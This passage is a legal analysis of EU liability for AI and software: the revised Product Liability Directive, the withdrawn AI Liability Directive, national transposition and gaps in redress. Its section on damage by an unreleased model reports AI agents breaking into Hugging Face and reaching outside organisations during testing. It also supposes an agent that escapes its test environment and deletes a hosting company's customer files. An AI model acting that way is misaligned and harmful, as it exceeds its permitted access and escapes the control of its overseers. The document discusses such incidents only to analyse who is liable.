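The manufacturer supplied the update, so it can't argue that the controller was safe when it left the factory. Starting a fire in ordinary use is probably an obvious malfunction, but she must first show that the controller caused the fire, which may be hard if the device burned. She would ask for the update's test results and the temperature data on the manufacturer's servers. If the manufacturer withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If the records are too technical to settle the matter, she can rely on the rule for complex cases, perhaps by showing that the same update overheated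 other homes.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Burns, medical costs and lost income | Yes; compensation for pain depends on national law |
| Diagnosed psychological injury | Yes |
| Furniture | Yes, without the 1985 PLD's 500 ECU threshold |
| Printed family photos | Yes, as property, although their financial value may be small |
| Digital family photos | Yes, including recovery costs, but there may be no financial loss if she has a free backup |
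| Server used only for work, and the work data on it | No |
| The controller itself | No |
| The boiler | Yes, since she added the controller herself; no if the boiler's maker had built it in |

If she had also kept her family photos on the server, the server would count as mixed-use property and she could claim for it, though still not for the work files. If the manufacturer had sent a corrective update and she had carelessly failed to install it, the court could reduce her compensation.

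If the update starts no fire but doubles her gas bill, her loss is purely economic, and she would have to rely on her contract or on national negligence law. If the controller reveals to strangers when she is away, the harm is to her privacy, and she would have to use data protection law. If a landlord uses the controller to give tenants of one ethnic group less heat, their claim falls under equality law. Article 6 limits compensation to death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of data, and the preamble states that economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The rejected job applicant therefore has no claim under the revised PLD, even if the recruitment software was defective.

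### Safety rules and the delay of the AI Act

If a product breaches a mandatory safety rule, a claimant may not have to argue about what level of safety the public is entitled to expect. The directive's preamble cites the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which has applied since 13 December 2024. The regulation requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products where no more specific EU safety law covers the risk.

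This general duty adds little in court, since proving that a heating controller was unsafe is nearly the same as proving that it was defective. Manufacturers' narrower duty to analyse a product's risks before selling it may help more. If disclosure shows that the company never considered overheating, the owner can point to a breach without explaining the algorithm. The company would reply that a missing analysis is a paperwork failure, and courts will have to decide whether the duty was meant to prevent fires. A recall is relevant evidence but does not create a presumption.

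The AI Act was supposed to add more specific rules. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the revised PLD's preamble states that a product without legally required logging should be presumed defective. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and gas appliances.

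The later date matters more for product claims because AI in machines can injure people, while recruitment and credit systems mostly cause losses that the revised PLD does not cover. If the heating controller is a safety component of a gas boiler, it may be high-risk, but its owner could not rely on a breach of the high-risk duties after a fire in 2027. The gap may continue even after those duties start to apply, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. In the meantime, claimants can still use the other presumptions and other safety laws, but they lose a way to prove a defect from missing records, which matters when the system is hard to understand.

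### National laws in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. The original text applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 PLD continued to apply only to products placed on the market before that date. Neither law would have covered a product first placed on the market on 9 December. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December" and treated the original date as an obvious error in every language.

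Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that three countries had finished transposing the directive: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since transposed the directive. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), on the Bundestag's website, announced the vote for 8 October. The law passed that day and appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article by an Austrian software maker. Austria published a draft only in late October, and its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

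A directive does not by itself bind a private manufacturer, so if a member state transposes it late, victims may have to rely on the old national law. Someone injured in Austria by a product first sold on 10 December would have to sue under the old Austrian act unless parliament backdates the new one. Judges must interpret the old act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows, but they can hardly disregard its €500 deductible for property damage. The victim might then have a claim against the state for its delay.

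German industry used the transposition to repeat its objections. The BDI, the national industry federation, belongs to BusinessEurope, the EU employers' lobby. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026), it welcomed the absence of extra national rules but criticised the inclusion of software, the disclosure rules, easier proof for claimants and the end of liability caps. These criticisms came too late, since the directive requires all four and forbids stricter or more lenient national laws unless it expressly allows them. The DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, argued that the bill's scope was wider than the directive required and that the bill lacked trade-secret safeguards that the directive would have permitted.

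The development risk defence is the main point on which countries may differ. They can keep existing laws that exclude it if they notify the Commission. New exclusions must be proportionate, serve a public interest and cover only specific categories of product. Finland plans to continue without the defence, so a manufacturer there would pay even for a flaw that nobody could have discovered. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines used as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Jones Day reports that Sweden also plans to keep it, partly to make insurance prices predictable. If no existing test could reveal a flaw in a learning system, the flaw might lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

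Other differences have a weaker legal basis. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for complex cases. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. Denmark wants to keep its own rules on the liability of distributors, and Lithuania's draft dropped the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised.

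## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive and the gaps it leaves

The revised PLD became law in just over two years, while the AILD made little progress. Because the AILD relied on the AI Act, legislators suspended discussions until that law was finished. They resumed discussions after the European Commission sent its updated text in July 2024. By then Parliament had approved the revised PLD, and opponents could ask why Europe needed a second liability law.

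### From suspension to withdrawal

A Council working party on civil law held only preliminary discussions. Stieffatre reported in *Timetable for AI liability directive coming into focus* that work had paused during Hungary's presidency of the Council and that Poland, which took over in January 2025, wanted to continue. Parliament's JURI committee had put Axel Voss in charge of the file. On 21 January his assistant, Kai Zenner, published a timetable with a six-week consultation from 3 February, a draft report on 4 June and final votes in early 2026.

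IMCO, which had to give an opinion on the proposal, debated it a week later. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively exchange. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the opinion, wanted to reject the proposal and first see how the revised PLD worked. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, called the directive "profoundly unnecessary". Social Democrats and the radical left supported it. Voss defended it as a way to bring 27 national laws closer together, but said he would consider dropping it if it added no value.

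On 11 February 2025, before his first consultation had closed, the Commission adopted a work programme whose annex listed the AILD among the proposals it intended to withdraw within six months (European Commission, 2025). It gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

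A week later IMCO voted to keep working on the file (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). On 20 May, however, the committee voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion rejecting the proposal (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its next digital simplification package (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability rules*).

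The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October as *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Parliament could still have challenged it before the Court of Justice, but its Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) decided against this on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* describes the majority as overwhelming. A lawsuit would probably have failed. The Court had accepted an earlier withdrawal in 2015, so the legal scholar Cristina Frattone predicted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that it would uphold this one unless the Commission had justified it inadequately.

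### Supporters and opponents outside Parliament

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal. It urged the Commission to review all legislation not yet agreed and said that new digital proposals must not be "driven by institutional inertia". Kroet reported that industry and consumer groups disagreed over whether the revised PLD already covered the problem.

Groups that wanted stronger liability rules also criticised the AILD. BEUC had objected in 2022 that consumers would still have to prove fault. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, thought the proposal underestimated how hard it is to get understandable evidence from self-learning systems, especially general-purpose ones, and noted that even defendants sometimes can't explain them. The proposal therefore had determined opponents, while many of the groups most likely to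 support it wanted a different law. Civil society organisations wrote to the Commission after it announced the withdrawal, but they asked for a robust liability framework, which the AILD did not fully provide.

The think tank CEPS (2025) argued that the withdrawal would also hurt businesses by denying them legal certainty. Frattone was less convinced, because the directive left the substance of liability to national law, so a company selling in ten countries would have needed advice on ten legal systems with or without it. In her view, victims lost more than businesses did. She is probably right, although companies did lose the prospect of common rules on evidence.

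### Why the Commission gave up

The best-documented explanation is the lack of support among governments. Sasdelli, a public affairs adviser at the law firm Bird & Bird, wrote in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that diplomats had been indifferent from the start. He also reported that Ioana Mazilescu, a DG JUST official, told IMCO on 18 February 2025 that the withdrawal was mainly due to the difficulties of the file. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* found no plans for government experts even to discuss the withdrawal.

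Still, "no foreseeable agreement" was a forecast, because the Council and Parliament had never negotiated over the AILD and neither had adopted a position. Lexis+ reported that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who handles relations with the two institutions, defended the withdrawals by pointing to proposals that were "stuck, at times for many years". But the AILD was less than two and a half years old, and legislators had spent much of that time deliberately waiting for the AI Act. A place on the February list was not final either, since a 2008 proposal on equal treatment was on it but is missing from the October notice. The Commission had offered to keep the AILD if legislators asked it to, but IMCO asked it not to. Even Voss's own group, the centre-right EPP, opposed the proposal in that committee.

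Opponents in IMCO relied mostly on the overlap with the revised PLD. Hahn said that stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. This is true only in the sense that a victim can always try national negligence law, and the AILD was proposed because that law is hard to use. The revised PLD does not help a rejected job applicant. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave a different reason. Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* quotes her as saying that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways". Uneven application is a good argument for a regulation but a poor one for having no EU rules, since national laws differ even more without them.

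The Commission was looking for proposals to abandon in early 2025 because of its simplification drive. Its *2025 Commission work programme* (European Commission, 2025) lists 37 intended withdrawals, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to "cut red tape". Lagodinsky, a German Green who sits on JURI, supported that goal but doubted the means in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). The drive alone does not explain why the AILD was on the list, because the Commission kept more than a hundred other pending proposals.

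Voss told IAPP that the explanation for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists". Industry did oppose the directive, and Hahn said openly that many stakeholders had asked her to have it withdrawn. But Voss was drawing an inference, and he offered no evidence that lobbyists had changed the Commission's mind.

The evidence for American pressure is weaker. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the AI summit in Paris, which ended on the day the Commission adopted its programme, and he met von der Leyen there. The Commission can hardly have drawn up a list of 37 withdrawals, with a reason for each, in response to a speech that week, and Złotowski had already called the AILD premature in January. The Commission could have anticipated American objections, but nothing published so far proves that it did. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, asked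 for the Commission's documents on the withdrawal, got no answer and sued for access. He spoke of giving the Commission a chance to clear up "rumours".

Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* attributes the withdrawal more to a failure to gather enough supporters than to a coordinated campaign of deregulation. This explanation fits the record best. Weak support made the AILD easy to drop, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to drop it when it did. Lobbying may have contributed to both.

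### What victims can use now

Fault-based claims for AI damage now depend on national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. France and Germany treat the same loss differently. Suppose a property website uses an AI system that wrongly marks a flat as let, and the landlord loses three months' rent. She has no contract with the system's developer. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, including financial damage, so she can sue the developer if she can prove carelessness. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects listed interests such as health, freedom and property, but her loss is purely economic. She would generally need to show that the developer broke a law meant to protect her or harmed her intentionally.

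The difference would also affect the rejected job applicant. French courts compensate the loss of a genuine chance, while German courts are generally unwilling to do so. German equality law allows her to claim from the employer, but limits compensation for the discrimination to three months' salary if she would not have got the job even without it. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, said that differences between national laws do not usually change outcomes very much. That may be true for a physical injury such as a broken leg, but the outcome of a claim for lost rent or a lost job can depend on the country.

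Access to evidence also varies. Frattone contrasts two national rulings. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against a Dutch system that looked for welfare fraud. The comparison is imperfect because one defendant was a private company and the other was the state. EU data protection law has since helped claimants in both countries. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The job applicant could use this ruling to learn why the system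 ranked her low, but probably not to obtain the developer's training records, which she would need to prove negligence.

Consumers who have a contract can also use the Digital Content Directive of 2019, which covers apps, online services and other digital content, including those that traders provide in exchange for personal data. If an AI budgeting app does not work as promised, its user can demand a repair, then a lower price or her money back. For a subscription, the trader has to prove that the service worked properly during the subscription period. However, the directive leaves damages to national law. If the app misses a payment and the bank charges her €300, she can use the directive to get a working app or a refund of her subscription, but not to recover the €300. A companion directive on the sale of goods applies similar rules to devices with built-in software, such as the heating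 controller that doubles its owner's gas bill.

DG JUST is addressing the manipulation of consumers separately, through consumer law. Its 2024 Digital Fairness Fitness Check examined whether three existing consumer laws still protect people online, and was a preparatory step towards a Digital Fairness Act. The S&D Group's *Digital Fairness Act*, a position paper from the Social Democrats in Parliament, lists infinite scrolling, subscription traps and misleading influencer marketing among the problems. A chatbot that pressures a lonely user to renew her subscription would raise similar concerns. The rules on unfair commercial practices already require member states to give consumers access to compensation. But these rules cover only what traders do to consumers, so they don't help businesses or a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot.

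### Damage by an unreleased model

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in summer 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described a Commission inquiry into incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents had reportedly reached outside organisations during testing. Neither of the 2022 proposals was written with such accidents in mind.

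Suppose a developer is testing an agent built on a model it has not released. The agent escapes its test environment, enters the servers of a French hosting company and deletes customers' files. The company spends €200,000 restoring them.

The revised PLD would give it no claim even if the model had been on sale for years, because Article 5 allows only natural persons to claim compensation.

A student whose holiday photos were on the server is a natural person, but Article 11 could still defeat her claim. Under that article, a manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The student could argue that a commercial developer's test is such a use, but the argument is weak for an experiment before release, particularly one run from California.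 It is stronger if the developer's staff in Dublin already use the unreleased model for their daily work. She might do better to sue the hosting company on the ground that poor security made its software defective. If she won, the company would have to pay for the damage the agent did to her as well as bear its own losses.

To recover its €200,000, the hosting company has to sue the developer for negligence. French law would probably decide the case, because EU rules normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. The server logs may make it easy to trace what the agent did. The company would find it much harder to prove that the developer was careless, for example in giving the agent internet access, because the developer holds the test plans and internal warnings and the industry has few settled standards for such tests.

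The AILD would have helped only a little. A general-purpose agent under test would rarely have counted as high-risk, so the disclosure rules would seldom have applied, and the presumption of causation addressed the easier part of this case. Ensuring that the hosting company is reliably paid would require a new rule, such as strict liability for damage caused during testing, because reviving the 2022 text would not be enough.

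### The calls for a new law

The incidents brought the subject back to Parliament, where members debated the global governance of AI in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026. In the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*, the Maltese Social Democrat Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk" and for which the manufacturer pays. The revised PLD already treats AI software much as it treats the charger, at least when someone is hurt. Stanciuc reports that she also wants something broader, a liability act covering testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

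Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, answered that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind. She considered the AI Act a complete rulebook. A week earlier, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen had also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. These claims do not address compensation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) cites Benifei's objection that fines can punish a company without paying its victims anything.

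Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said on the Commission's behalf that it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", with no agreement in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised PLD already covered certain aspects of liability. His account matches the evidence from 2025, but he did not explain what became of the promised assessment of a new proposal.

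Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) returned to that promise on 10 November. The liberal group, to which Hahn belongs, now named families' access to redress as one question for the assessment, but did not ask for a new directive. The main speaker at its seminar was Megan Garcia, an American lawyer whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. She believes that chatbots on Character.AI contributed to his death. A European family in her position would have better prospects than the job applicant or the hosting company. It could claim under the revised PLD if the chatbot reached the market after the new rules took effect, but it would still have to link the death to a defect. The chatbot company could argue that a chatbot's words are information, not a product.

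### The United States and the United Kingdom

A federal judge in Florida considered that argument in Garcia's case against Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed as far as they concerned the design of the app and not the ideas expressed in the chats. The distinction resembles the one in Krone between a newspaper and the advice printed in it. American claimants also have broad rights to demand documents from the other side before trial, so they have less need for a disclosure rule like the AILD's.

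The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, and states have begun to legislate piecemeal. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A hosting company harmed by someone else's AI agent is an example of such a third party.

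The United Kingdom left the EU before the revised PLD existed and still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the 1985 PLD. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability in 2025 that covers software and AI. For now, British claimants still cannot be sure whether software on its own counts as a product.
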